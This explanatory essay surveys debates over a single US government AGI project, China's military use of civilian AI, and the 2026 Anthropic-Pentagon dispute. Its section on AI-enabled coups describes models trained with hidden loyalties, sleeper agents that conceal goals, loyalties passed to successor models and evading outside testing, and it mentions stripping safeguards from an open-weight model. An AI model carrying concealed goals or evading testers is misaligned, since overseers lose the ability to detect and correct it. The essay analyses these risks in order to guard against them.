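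By October 2026 the US government had embraced the AI race but had not set up a single state-run project. The leading American developers were still separate companies competing for customers. The government had given the NSA a role in evaluating frontier models, but not control of their development. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes the Trump administration's promise to dismantle "unnecessary regulatory barriers" and the president's slogan, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

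Aschenbrenner's forecast of a government AGI project by the end of 2028 will be hard to prove wrong, because he allowed in Situational Awareness that the project might look like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. If a few large defence contracts count, the forecast could come true without the centralisation that worries his critics.

### Races at home and with China

Aschenbrenner and the Commission both assumed that pooling American effort would help. Forethought, a research organisation that studies how to prepare for advanced AI, tested that assumption in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a rough note it revised in March 2025. The note compares a single Western project with several, looking at competition between Western developers, competition with China, concentration of power and theft of model weights.

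A merger would ease the pressure on Western developers to skimp on safety, although teams inside one project may still compete. Forethought thinks the benefit may be smaller than it looks, because a government could also restrain several companies through regulation. Competition can even make developers more careful. Companies look for faults in each other's systems, publish safety research to appear responsible, and build safer products if customers want them and can tell the difference. Customers can notice that a chatbot gives bad advice, but they cannot judge how a company handles a dangerous model it has not released.

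The effect on the race with China could go either way. Combining all the West's chips would probably speed up the project's work at first and so increase the United States' lead. A bigger lead would let the United States slow down later, ideally between the arrival of human-level AI and of superintelligence, when Forethought thinks safety work will be most valuable. If the United States were one year ahead and pooling chips stretched this to 18 months, it could pause for six months and still have its original lead.

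But China might respond by merging its own developers, perhaps more efficiently. It might also try to slow the Americans down, for example by blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. Within the United States, a single project would probably be more bureaucratic and try fewer ideas. And if politicians had justified it as the way to beat China, they would find it hard to order a pause, however large the lead. The Manhattan Project's staff kept working after Germany's defeat, even though they had been hurrying to build the bomb before Germany did.

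### Concentrated power and stolen weights

Forethought is more confident that a single project would concentrate power. Merging rival developers would remove competitors who have the expertise to notice misconduct and a motive to expose it. It would also remove the commercial pressure to sell the best systems to everyone, so people outside the project would have weaker AI than they otherwise would. The project and the government would also grow closer, because the president would give one project more attention than he would give any one of five.

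Good design could soften these effects. A government could license many companies to adapt the project's models and sell access to them. It could also forbid the project to lobby politicians or invest in the media. But the people in charge could reverse these policies, whereas a company with competitors keeps selling its products because it needs the money. Forethought worries that with enough concentration a small group could seize permanent control, and that even without a coup fewer people would have a say in how society develops.

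The effect on theft is less clear. A single project could use the government's best protection, but foreign intelligence services would probably attack it sooner and harder. Larger projects also have more staff and buildings, so a very large one could offer a thief more ways in than several small ones. Forethought concludes that a merger would probably do more to keep the weights from criminals and weaker states than from China, which has the resources to keep trying and would have more reason to. Los Alamos gives some support to this worry, since Soviet spies obtained the bomb's design despite the project's heavy security.

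The overall verdict is that it's "very unclear whether centralizing would be good or bad". It would have both good and bad effects, and nobody knows how large they are. For example, a merger might make the United States more likely to reach AGI before China but also more likely to become a dictatorship, and people would disagree about how to weigh these effects even if they knew their size.

Forethought guesses that centralising AGI development in a single state-run project would do more harm than good. Its staff think the increase in concentrated power would be extreme, and they doubt that the benefits would make up for it. They think China would probably speed up in response, and that the American government could regulate several companies and protect their model weights without merging them. They admit that they could easily be wrong, because good regulation is hard, they are not security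 experts, and China may lack the chips to respond.

Forethought's guess that several companies would be better than a single state project depends heavily on a competent government, but so does the opposite guess. A government that can't regulate four companies may be no better at restraining its own project. Forethought therefore thinks that designing either arrangement well matters more than which one the government picks.

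The costs of training frontier models keep rising and may eventually leave only one project able to pay, so some people think a merger is inevitable and skip this comparison. Forethought replies that rising costs point to fewer projects but not necessarily to one. If AGI earns more than twice what it costs to develop, two projects can split the income and both survive. The more serious worry is that one company will automate its own research and leave the rest behind. A government could limit that company's lead by making it sell cheap access to models almost as good as its best, or sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used for its best.

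### How a coup could need almost nobody

To overthrow a government, a plotter usually needs soldiers to join him or stay in their barracks, civil servants to run the ministries and everyone else to keep going to work. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, some with only a few battalions, but coups are rare in established democracies, where soldiers expect one another to remain loyal to the constitution. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that sufficiently advanced AI could remove the need for all these people.

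The same kind of dependence restrained President Bush in 2004. He narrowed the NSA's secret surveillance when a few of his own appointees were about to resign. If AI systems trained to obey him had been doing those jobs, he would not have faced resignations.

An AI system is "loyal" to someone here if its developers have trained it to put that person's instructions first. This could happen openly. A president might insist, with some justification, that military robots obey him because he is the commander-in-chief. The developers might then train the robots to follow both the law and the president without settling which comes first. In a constitutional crisis, when the president and the courts disagree about what is legal, the robots might side with the president. It is hard to write rules for such cases in advance, and in wartime generals might deploy the robots before good rules exist.

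Developers could also give a system a hidden loyalty, so that it appears to serve the army or a ministry while working for somebody else. Researchers have already built simple "sleeper agents", models that conceal a goal until they get a chance to act on it. Hiding such a loyalty in a widely used model today would take a lot of skilled work, and a colleague would probably notice. Forethought argues that if AI did the engineering, a company's chief executive might be able to do it alone. The executive could then have each generation of AI pass the loyalty on to the next.

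The remaining danger is that only a few people have access to the best AI. They might use it to break into the army's computers, design weapons or find loopholes in the constitution, while their opponents had only much weaker AI. Companies already use new models internally for months before releasing them. Developers will probably withhold the most dangerous abilities from the public for longer, with good reason, and fewer employees will need access as AI takes over research. An executive or a president could demand an exception to these restrictions.

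Forethought combines all three dangers in a fictional story set in 2030. The American government merges frontier AI development into "Project Prometheus" and puts Dr Nathan Reeves in charge. Reeves replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. He comes to fear that the Pentagon will misuse the technology, so he consults an AI adviser that only he can use. It suggests making all future systems secretly loyal to him, and he orders this. Outside testers find nothing wrong because the project's AI is so far ahead of theirs. The army fields drones and tanks that the project's systems helped build. When the president is about to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves orders combat robots to surround the White House and declares himself head of state.

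At every step, Reeves gives AI a job that used to require people who could have stopped him. His researchers might have refused to hide the loyalty, or told a newspaper, and human soldiers might have ignored his orders.

The story also shows why Forethought thinks a single project makes a coup easier. Two safeguards are impossible in the story because there are no other developers of similar ability. With several such developers, one could test another's drones with AI good enough to find the hidden loyalty, and the army could buy from more than one supplier so that a single corrupted model did not control everything.

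This is a scenario, not a forecast, and it depends on strong assumptions. The army must have replaced enough soldiers that those who remain can't resist, and the testers must be hopelessly outmatched. Forethought acknowledged in April 2025 that all three dangers required AI much more advanced than any that then existed. Its staff argued for preparing early, saying that the relevant abilities might arrive quickly and that a leader who already had them would not welcome new limits.

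### Objections to the coup argument

One objection is that people may lose control of AI altogether, in which case it hardly matters who was in charge of it. A single project might be worth some extra risk of a coup if it made it easier to pause and test. Forethought doubts this but has not modelled the trade-off. Its staff put the danger from AI with the wrong goals at less than 10 per cent, a lower estimate than many of their colleagues give.

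The case for a single project depends heavily on that estimate. Suppose a single project would cut the risk of AI takeover by a fifth and add three percentage points to the risk of a permanent dictatorship, and that both outcomes are equally bad. If the takeover risk starts at 10 per cent, the project removes two points of risk and adds three, but if it starts at 50 per cent, the project removes ten and adds three. Someone who thinks AI takeover is likely could therefore accept the whole coup argument and still want a single project, provided it did reduce the takeover risk. It might not if China sped up in response.

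The two dangers also overlap. Forethought points out that AI with hidden goals of its own might help a plotter seize power and then oust him. Checking models for secret loyalties would help guard against both dangers.

Another objection is that private companies may concentrate power just as badly. They may not remain competitors for long, and voters can't remove a chief executive. Forethought agrees, and considers company leaders the people most likely to insert secret loyalties into AI systems. Aschenbrenner cited this danger in arguing for state control. The best reply is that a chief executive who attempted a coup would have to defeat the army, whereas a state project puts the strongest AI and the army under the same people from the start. This reply is much weaker if the army already depends on one company's AI, because the government might then have little to resist with, whoever formally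 owned the company.

A more hopeful objection is that nobody will stay ahead for long enough to stage a coup. Rivals may copy each advance within months, or sooner through spying. Rendall and colleagues report that some analysts expect espionage to make any lead short-lived. Sceptics add that even brilliant inventions must be procured and manufactured before they have any effect. If so, rivals would catch up before Reeves received his robots.

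Forethought replies that a lead of a few months could be enormous if AI did years of research in that time. A state project would also try to slow the spread of its technology. It could keep its methods secret, and the government could deny chips to competitors, which might preserve the lead for many years. The prospect of quick copying is therefore less reassuring with a single state project than with several companies.

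### A state project with brakes

In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) examines how to make such a project safer if it happens, drawing on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance. She takes no position on whether a government should merge AI development, which most of these writers discuss.

Her design starts with ensuring that the people in charge hear bad news. Technical teams would report on their models at regular intervals, after each set increase in effective computing power (the amount of computing adjusted for better methods), and whenever a model showed one of a list of dangerous abilities. Urgent warnings would go to the president and the project's leaders at the same time. Her precedent is a message system for American intelligence that began in 1959 and within a year cut the time for critical reports to reach the White House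 from nine and a half hours to less than one. The NSA ran that system, and she suggests that the agency could run the new one.

Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run immediately, much as any worker on a Toyota production line can pull a cord to stop the line. Longer halts would need approval from more senior staff. The person carrying out the order would have no contact with the model, in case it had learned to talk people out of such decisions.

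Developers would also have to stop at fixed points, for example before training a model, using it inside the project or giving it new permissions. To continue, they would have to present a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the next step was safe. A supermajority of a board of civilian technical experts would have to approve it. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing safety case for AI much more advanced than today's, so she expects the project to be paused some of the time.

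A single project would have an advantage in keeping to such limits. Companies have published similar ones, but competition gives them an excuse to relax them. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a clause in the safety policy of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, that let it lower its safeguards if a less careful competitor was pulling ahead. A single project could set one standard and would face no domestic rivals, though a foreign rival would still put pressure on it.

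She also wants staff to have a proper way to disagree. A panel outside the objector's chain of command would hear the case, a representative could speak for anyone who wanted to stay anonymous, and the objector could appeal. In 1945 Leo Szilard had to send his petition through General Groves, who held it for a week. Truman could ignore the scientists who advised against the hydrogen bomb, but Congress would give this board legal power to block decisions.

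A president might still remove its members, as Trump did with three members of the Privacy Board. Similar removals could stop an AGI board from voting. The law would have to state what happens in that case, and the safest rule would be that training stays paused until the board can meet.

Forethought would divide power further. It recommends oversight by courts, legislative committees and perhaps allied governments, and it would prevent any one person from commanding enough military robots to stage a coup. In its earlier note, Forethought suggested limiting the state's role to safety tests and the first and most expensive stage of training. The project would share models nearly as good as its best with private companies, which would adapt and sell them. That would keep some of the security of a single project without giving the government the only access to powerful AI. However, more companies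 would hold models worth stealing.

### Foreign shareholders and public programmes

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes another way to spread control, which is to leave AGI to companies and encourage people and governments all over the world to buy their shares. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) compares this model with a national project. The host government would still regulate safety and could block a dangerous product, but it would promise not to nationalise the companies. Foreign powers, including rivals such as China, could each own perhaps up to 20 per cent, which would give them a share of the profits, some votes and less reason to race or to sabotage the work.

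Bostrom argues that world share ownership would be fairer than an American state project, which would exclude the 95.8 per cent of people who live outside the United States. On the Gini scale, where 0 means equal shares and 1 means one person has everything, he puts a nationalised project at about 0.96 and world share ownership at about 0.90 to 0.92. The difference is modest, and both figures are close to the top of the scale. The 0.96 figure assumes that all Americans would have equal influence over a state project, which he thinks is optimistic.

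Bostrom's plan has the practical advantage of being close to the existing arrangement, in which anyone with savings can buy shares in some of the companies that develop frontier models or make their chips. But foreign shareholders would need to trust that Washington would respect their votes once it regarded the company as vital to its defence. Bostrom suggests writing the promises into treaties and placing some data centres abroad, where other governments could seize them if the United States broke its word. Aschenbrenner would presumably object that those data centres would be easier to spy on. Bostrom also leaves open whether there should be one company or several. A single company could concentrate power almost as much as a state project would if the government held back its competitors.

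A government could instead run its own project mostly in public, as the United States ran the Apollo programme. Congress voted on the budget every year, and private contractors built most of the equipment. When a fire killed three astronauts during a rehearsal in January 1967, NASA published its investigation, both houses of Congress held hearings, and no American astronaut flew for more than a year and a half. Apollo was a race against the Soviet Union, so urgency does not have to rule out scrutiny.

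Apollo is a poor comparison when it comes to theft, because stolen model weights are ready to use, while a spy who copied the plans of a moon rocket would still have had to build one. An AGI project on Apollo's lines could publish its budget, test results and accident reports while keeping the weights and training methods secret. It would have to withhold some test results, since a detailed account of how a model broke into a bank's computer systems would help people who wanted to do the same.

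### The case against racing

All these plans assume that somebody will build AGI as soon as possible. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the reasons for a race are also reasons to avoid one. Advocates of a race believe that the first state with superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this. Katzke and Futerman accept both beliefs for the sake of argument and ask what would follow.

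If superintelligence could disable another country's nuclear forces, China and Russia would have reason to attack an American project before it succeeded. They might use sabotage or a limited strike on the data centres, hoping that the United States would not risk nuclear war by retaliating. The danger would not arise if China and Russia did not understand the stakes, but the argument for racing assumes that they do. Secrecy would also prevent an attack, but a project this large would be very hard to hide. China and Russia might also hold back because they expected to win the race themselves, in which case the United States could not count on winning it.

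Katzke and Futerman see two further problems even for a state that wins the race. A system able to defeat a great power's army would be just as dangerous to its owner if it escaped control, and racing would leave less time to learn how to control it. If the state did keep control, the few people in charge of the system would gain enormous power over their fellow citizens, which would threaten the democracy the race was supposed to protect.

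Katzke and Futerman conclude that governments face a "trust dilemma" rather than a prisoner's dilemma. The two differ in how each side ranks the outcomes. Suppose a government values restraint by both sides at 4, racing alone at 3, a race between both at 2 and holding back while the other races at 1. It should hold back if it thinks the other side is more likely than not to do the same. If racing alone were worth 5, it would be in a prisoner's dilemma and should race whatever it expected the other side to do. Which dilemma applies depends on whether a country that won the race would be better off than if nobody had raced. Katzke and Futerman think it would not, because of the dangers of war, losing control of the AI and domestic tyranny. Someone who trusts American institutions and expects AI to be easy to control could reasonably disagree.

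A trust dilemma is much easier to manage if each side can check on the other. Katzke and Futerman are hopeful about this because they expect a superintelligence project to look very different from ordinary civilian AI. But Rendall and colleagues note that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are often wrong. Companies also use the same chips and many of the same methods for civilian products. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that a national project work on better checks from the start, including controls built into the chips, so that its leaders have an alternative if racing comes to look too dangerous.

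Others have reached similar conclusions with different arguments. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warned that rivals would respond to an American Manhattan Project with sabotage, and they thought the threat of sabotage might deter every side from seeking dominance. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues used a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

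The case for a single state-run project depends heavily on what China is doing. Aschenbrenner thought the Chinese government would probably launch a formidable AGI effort of its own. Rendall and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". If they are right, the United States still has time to seek an agreement, and an American crash programme might persuade China to start racing.

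## China's party-state and its access to civilian AI

Advocates of a single American AGI project often cite China as the main reason for one, but as far as outsiders can tell, China has no such project. McFaul and Bresnick, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), write in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* that competing companies, not the government, build the country's strongest models. The Chinese Communist Party nevertheless claims the authority to use what these companies make. The laws that say so are public, but it is much harder to find out how the party uses them.

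### Military-civil fusion

Chinese leaders have long wanted the arms industry and the civilian economy to help each other. In 1978 Deng Xiaoping encouraged state arms makers to produce civilian goods. The policy called military-civil fusion dates from 2007. Xi Jinping, the party's leader since 2012, has used it mainly to bring civilian technology into the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the party's armed forces. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) describes a second aim, to make the inefficient state arms companies compete with outsiders.

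In January 2017 the party's Politburo set up a commission to direct the policy and put Xi in charge. The official announcement, Xinhua's *Xi to head central commission for integrated military, civilian development* (2017), describes its responsibilities as "decision-making, deliberation and coordination". The commission reports to the Politburo and to the Politburo's Standing Committee, a smaller group at the top of the party. Xi leads both, and the commission's members came from them, according to The Diplomat's *China's Answer to the US Military Industrial Complex* (2017), so its supervisors were largely its own members.

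The government presents the policy as an economic reform. At its second meeting the commission called for lower barriers, a fair policy environment and shared technology, staff and equipment, according to China Policy's *promoting civil–military collaboration*. Foreign ministry spokespeople have answered American criticism by saying that many countries, including the United States, combine civilian and military resources. That is true, and much of the cooperation in China may well be voluntary, because companies have commercial reasons to work with the army. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* mentions subsidies and tax incentives for companies that adapt their products for military use.

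Officials now use the phrase "military-civil fusion" less often in public, for unclear reasons, but the policy continues. In August 2026 China revised its National Defence Mobilisation Law for the first time in 16 years. The new text defines mobilisation as turning economic and social strength into defence strength, and it includes advanced technology, according to the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao (2026). The newspaper describes a system in which the state tracks the resources of companies and laboratories in peacetime so that it can quickly convert them to military use in a war.

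On 9 October the party and the government issued an "opinion", a policy statement that is not itself law. It called for the use of AI throughout industry, and for monitoring, risk warnings and emergency plans to keep the technology "secure, reliable and controllable" (National Law Review, *China Issues Opinion on Developing New Quality Productive Forces*, 2026).

### The duty to help intelligence agencies

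China's legislature passed the National Intelligence Law in June 2017 and amended it in April 2018. China Justice Observer's *National Intelligence Law of China (2018)* (2018) lists the amended version as valid. Article 7 requires every organisation and citizen to "support, assist and cooperate with" state intelligence work "in accordance with the law", and to keep secret what they learn of it. (The quotations are from a rough, apparently automatic translation of the official text, the National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic* (2017).) Article 14 lets the intelligence agencies ask companies and individuals for help, and article 28 lets the authorities detain for up to 15 days people who obstruct them. The Government of Canada's *China’s intelligence law and the country’s future intelligence competitions* notes that the law describes the agencies in general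 terms without naming them, and makes clear that they support party rule.

On paper, the law also limits the agencies. Article 8 requires them to respect human rights and the lawful interests of organisations, and article 27 lets anyone report an abuse. In 2019 Premier Li Keqiang denied that the government asked Chinese companies to spy on other countries, and said that doing so would be inconsistent with Chinese law. But a company that thought a request was unlawful would have to complain to officials or courts under the party's leadership.

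American law can compel companies too. Yahoo refused to obey surveillance orders in 2007, fought them in the secret surveillance court and lost. But the judges who heard the case did not answer to the president, and the public eventually learned about it.

Outsiders don't know how often Chinese agencies invoke article 14 of the intelligence law, because article 7 obliges companies to keep quiet. The law lets the agencies demand an AI company's help, but it is not evidence that any particular company has given it. The party can also get cooperation without invoking the law, because executives have seen what regulators can do to a company whose founder criticises them. In November 2020, about ten days after Jack Ma, the founder of the payments company Ant Group, criticised regulators in a speech, they stopped the company's share sale, which would have been the largest in history.

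### Who sells AI to the army

The best public evidence of what happens in practice comes from the army's purchasing notices. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded and published in 2023 and 2024. They found the notices with keyword searches and language models, used language models to extract the details, and checked a sample by hand. "AI-related" covered drones, simulators and logistics systems as well as chatbots. The contracts went to 1,560 organisations, and the researchers looked closely at the 338 that won at least two.

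Of these 338 suppliers, 243 were companies that reported no state ownership. They won 764 contracts, more than either the state-owned companies or the universities and research institutes. The state-owned companies won larger contracts, averaging about $747,000, compared with about $170,000 for the 243 companies. These 243 received about a quarter of the money in contracts whose notices gave a price. The most successful of them, iFlytek Digital, won 20 contracts, while one state electronics group won 90.

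Reporting no state ownership is weak evidence that a company is private. Sichuan Tengden reports none, although two provincial governments have invested heavily in it. The company sold a combat drone to the PLA's Rocket Force, one of the first known cases of the PLA buying a complete weapon system from outside the state arms industry. McFaul and colleagues acknowledge that many of the 243 companies almost certainly have indirect or hidden ties to the state.

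The data have larger gaps. Contracts with a published price, including those of one-time winners, totalled $535.5 million over two years, while China spends several hundred billion dollars a year on its military. Secret contracts are missing, and a company that does well on a public contract may go on to win secret ones. The researchers also couldn't tell whether military-civil fusion had brought in the newcomers or they would have come anyway as China's technology industry grew. An earlier CSET study analysed 343 AI-related contracts from 2020, but it also covered purchases by state arms companies, so comparing the totals would not measure growth.

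Even with these gaps, the notices don't look like those of a closed, Soviet-style programme. Nearly 3,800 organisations bid for contracts. East China Normal University, which an Australian register of military ties rated "low risk", won five.

### What the army asks for

Requests for bids give more detail than award notices. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) draws on more than 9,000 AI-related requests from the same two years. Most of those reviewed had small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months, which suggests that units were experimenting. Units asked for software to help commanders choose targets, sensors to find American ships and submarines, and tools to make deepfakes. Some requests were for systems that recognise people by their face or the way they walk, which could be as useful against Chinese citizens as against foreign soldiers.

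A request shows what a unit wanted, but not whether anyone delivered it or whether it worked. The requests are no longer online, and the researchers did not cite individual documents because they were sensitive, so others cannot easily check the quotations.

Units have also asked for particular companies' models. McFaul and Bresnick describe a request from August 2025 for a system using a DeepSeek model to translate documents and analyse flight paths, and another for a DeepSeek-based system to command groups of unmanned vehicles. Reuters journalists saw a dozen tenders that year that indicated the use of DeepSeek and one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen (Reuters, in the Taipei Times, 2025). DeepSeek did not answer Reuters' questions. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* found dozens of documents in six months that called for DeepSeek.

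These requests don't show that DeepSeek took part. The company publishes its model weights, so a contractor can download them and run the model on the army's own computers without asking anyone, in which case the intelligence law is irrelevant.

Military researchers have also used foreign models without their owners' consent. In July 2026 a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, reported in NDTV's *Chinese Researchers Used OpenAI, Anthropic Models To Train Domestic AI*, found that researchers with military links often trained small models on the outputs of American ones. Members of one military intelligence unit used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to summarise sensitive source code, then trained a domestic model on the summaries. The Chinese government rejects American accusations of improper copying, accuses Washington of "hegemonism" and says that American companies do similar things.

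### Whether bad news reaches Xi

The party checks its own army. Discipline inspectors investigate officers, auditors examine accounts, and purchasing offices can ban suppliers that cheat. Since 2023 the internet regulator has vetted chatbots before companies offer them to the public, partly for politically unacceptable answers, but those rules do not cover systems that the public can't use. All these bodies answer to the party, and no Chinese legislator could publicly accuse an intelligence agency of searching a committee's computers, as Senator Feinstein did in 2014.

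The inspectors have brought down very senior people. Li Shangfu, who had run the PLA's equipment purchasing, lost his post as defence minister in 2023, and the party expelled him the next year for bribery and other offences. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations into Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, two members of the Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs and which commands the armed forces. Lim (2026) reports in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* that only one of the six men Xi appointed to the commission in 2022 remains, a career discipline inspector who has never commanded troops in the field.

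These cases may show that the system can catch wrongdoing at the top, but the authorities publish so few details that outsiders struggle to tell corruption from political disloyalty. The cases also suggest, but do not prove, that Xi received false reports for years, because an official who takes a supplier's bribes has a strong reason to say that the supplier's equipment works. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that American intelligence agencies believed corruption had left some Chinese missiles filled with water instead of fuel. China has not confirmed this.

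Punishment may also make officers report less honestly. According to a summary by the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN, Lim argues that officers who fear a purge will exaggerate how ready their units are, and that AI given their figures will make the false numbers look objectively confirmed. Lim infers this from the officers' incentives, which resemble those that led Soviet officers to mislead Gorbachev. Lim's main data are keyword counts from the army's official newspaper. It ran 45 articles in 2018 and 153 in 2025 insisting that human commanders keep the final say over AI, though its coverage of AI also grew, from 967 articles to 2,513. Lim notes that the counts show what the army's leadership authorises, not what officers privately think.

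If he is right about the incentives, the purges and the AI purchases make each other's problems worse. Probasco and colleagues report that the PLA sees AI partly as a way to make up for weak officers, so it would rely on AI most where the people supplying the data were least trustworthy.

### Many developers under one party

People who fear party control can cite iFlytek, the former parent of iFlytek Digital, which helped build a system to recognise and monitor voices on a mass scale and played a key part in government surveillance in Xinjiang and Tibet. The party commands the army and the police, leads the courts and censors the press, so if the police misuse a civilian model or the army's version fails, hardly any of the people who know about it are free to disclose it.

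Others can reply that nobody in China has a monopoly on the technology. Most Chinese AI laboratories publish their models' code and weights, according to *Two Loops*, a staff paper for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (Luong, 2026). By March 2026 developers had made more than 100,000 adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen models. No ministry could recall all those copies, and foreigners can test the models. NIST, for example, called a model from the Chinese company Zhipu the most capable open-weight model for cyber operations yet released, according to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026). Soviet ministries could far more easily hide what their laboratories had made.

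Several Chinese companies can build advanced AI, and anyone can download many of their models. The Communist Party still decides how soldiers and police use the technology, and who may know about that use. Outsiders can find flaws in a model by studying its published weights, but they can't learn from the weights which targets a commander chose with the model's help.

The spread of capability also creates a risk. The House committee, in a report written with the House select committee on China, warned that anyone could strip the safeguards from Zhipu's model with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

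Chinese companies may not keep publishing their best work. The House report describes open release as a state strategy, funded partly by state investment funds and subsidised computing, to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. Both committees want tougher policies on China and some of their evidence is classified, so the claim about motive needs caution. The committees also mention reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. Restrictions would leave the older weights in circulation but make the newest systems harder for outsiders to judge, even if the companies kept competing inside China. That competition would also end if China merged its developers in response to an American project.

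## The US military and the limits set by AI suppliers, 2026

Unlike DeepSeek, the leading American developers keep the weights of their best models private, so the US military has to negotiate for access to those models. In 2026 one of these developers, Anthropic, refused the military's terms, and the two sides spent most of the year in court.

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Anthropic's model Claude in 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months and cleared it for Top Secret work. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million, one of four such deals with AI companies that year.

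Anthropic's terms let the Pentagon use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and to attack computer networks. They ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks without a person deciding. Both limits were only promises in a contract. Anthropic could not see what soldiers asked Claude, and could not alter or shut down a model after handing it over.

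### The demand for "any lawful use"

In the autumn of 2025 the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department) wanted to add Anthropic's model Claude to GenAI.mil, its AI platform for staff. It told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

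Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, told technology executives in February that he wanted their models on networks at every classification level. The military uses classified networks to plan missions and choose targets, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon pushes AI companies to deploy unrestricted models on classified military networks*, which summarises a Reuters report. OpenAI, Google and xAI had already agreed to relax many of their usual limits for use on GenAI.mil, which is unclassified. Claude was then the only major chatbot available on classified networks.

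Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended them in emails to Michael between December and March. He thought Claude was not yet reliable enough to run a weapon by itself, an objection that better models might remove. He objected to surveillance because, he wrote, AI made new kinds of it possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address", and better models would make that problem worse. He also offered several times to help the department move to another supplier.

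Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that no supplier would ever hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The Act lets the government direct private industry for national defence. He was therefore threatening to treat Claude both as a danger to the military and as essential to it.

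Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the department the access it wanted.

### The supply chain label

On the afternoon of 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced on social media that he was having Anthropic labelled a supply chain risk. He also barred every company that does business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". The formal reasons came later, in a four-page memorandum by Michael dated 2 March, and Hegseth signed the designation the next day. The department then gave its staff 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

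Congress created the first version of this power in 2010 because it feared that foreign enemies would tamper with military computers. Michael argued that Anthropic posed a similar danger because it might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. He complained that the company had wanted an "approval role" in operations. He later said this meant Anthropic had offered to consider exceptions to its limits if the department telephoned in real time.

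He also objected that an Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's part in a military operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), press reports identified the operation as the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei had told the department before the designation that the company did not object to Claude's use in the operation.

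On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The email is hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. The military also used Claude in its war with Iran after the talks had failed, according to a CNBC report cited in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). This continued use is weaker evidence of bad faith, because an army can't replace its software immediately and Hegseth had allowed six months for the change.

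### Two laws and two courts

Anthropic had to bring two cases because Hegseth had relied on two laws. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled against most of them on 27 August. The law in her case, section 3252 of Title 10, covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a military system. She held that a company openly enforcing its contract does not fit that description.

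The government's account of the danger had also changed. Michael had first sworn that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. By the summer the government's lawyers no longer claimed that Anthropic could access a model already in use, and argued instead that Anthropic might "poison" a future version. They conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The department's rules required its under secretary for intelligence to provide the risk assessment, but Michael provided it instead, while he was negotiating with Anthropic.

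Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public. She also found that Hegseth had no power to ban defence contractors from doing unrelated business with the company. The department could still buy AI from another supplier.

The other case went to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, which alone hears challenges under the second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. On 8 April the judges refused to suspend the label while they considered the case. They were unwilling to manage the military's AI supply "during an active military conflict", as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

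On 25 September the judges upheld the label by two votes to one. The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". It found that training restrictions into Claude was enough to meet the definition. Anthropic could not alter a model after delivery, but this did not help its case because the military would eventually need a newer one.

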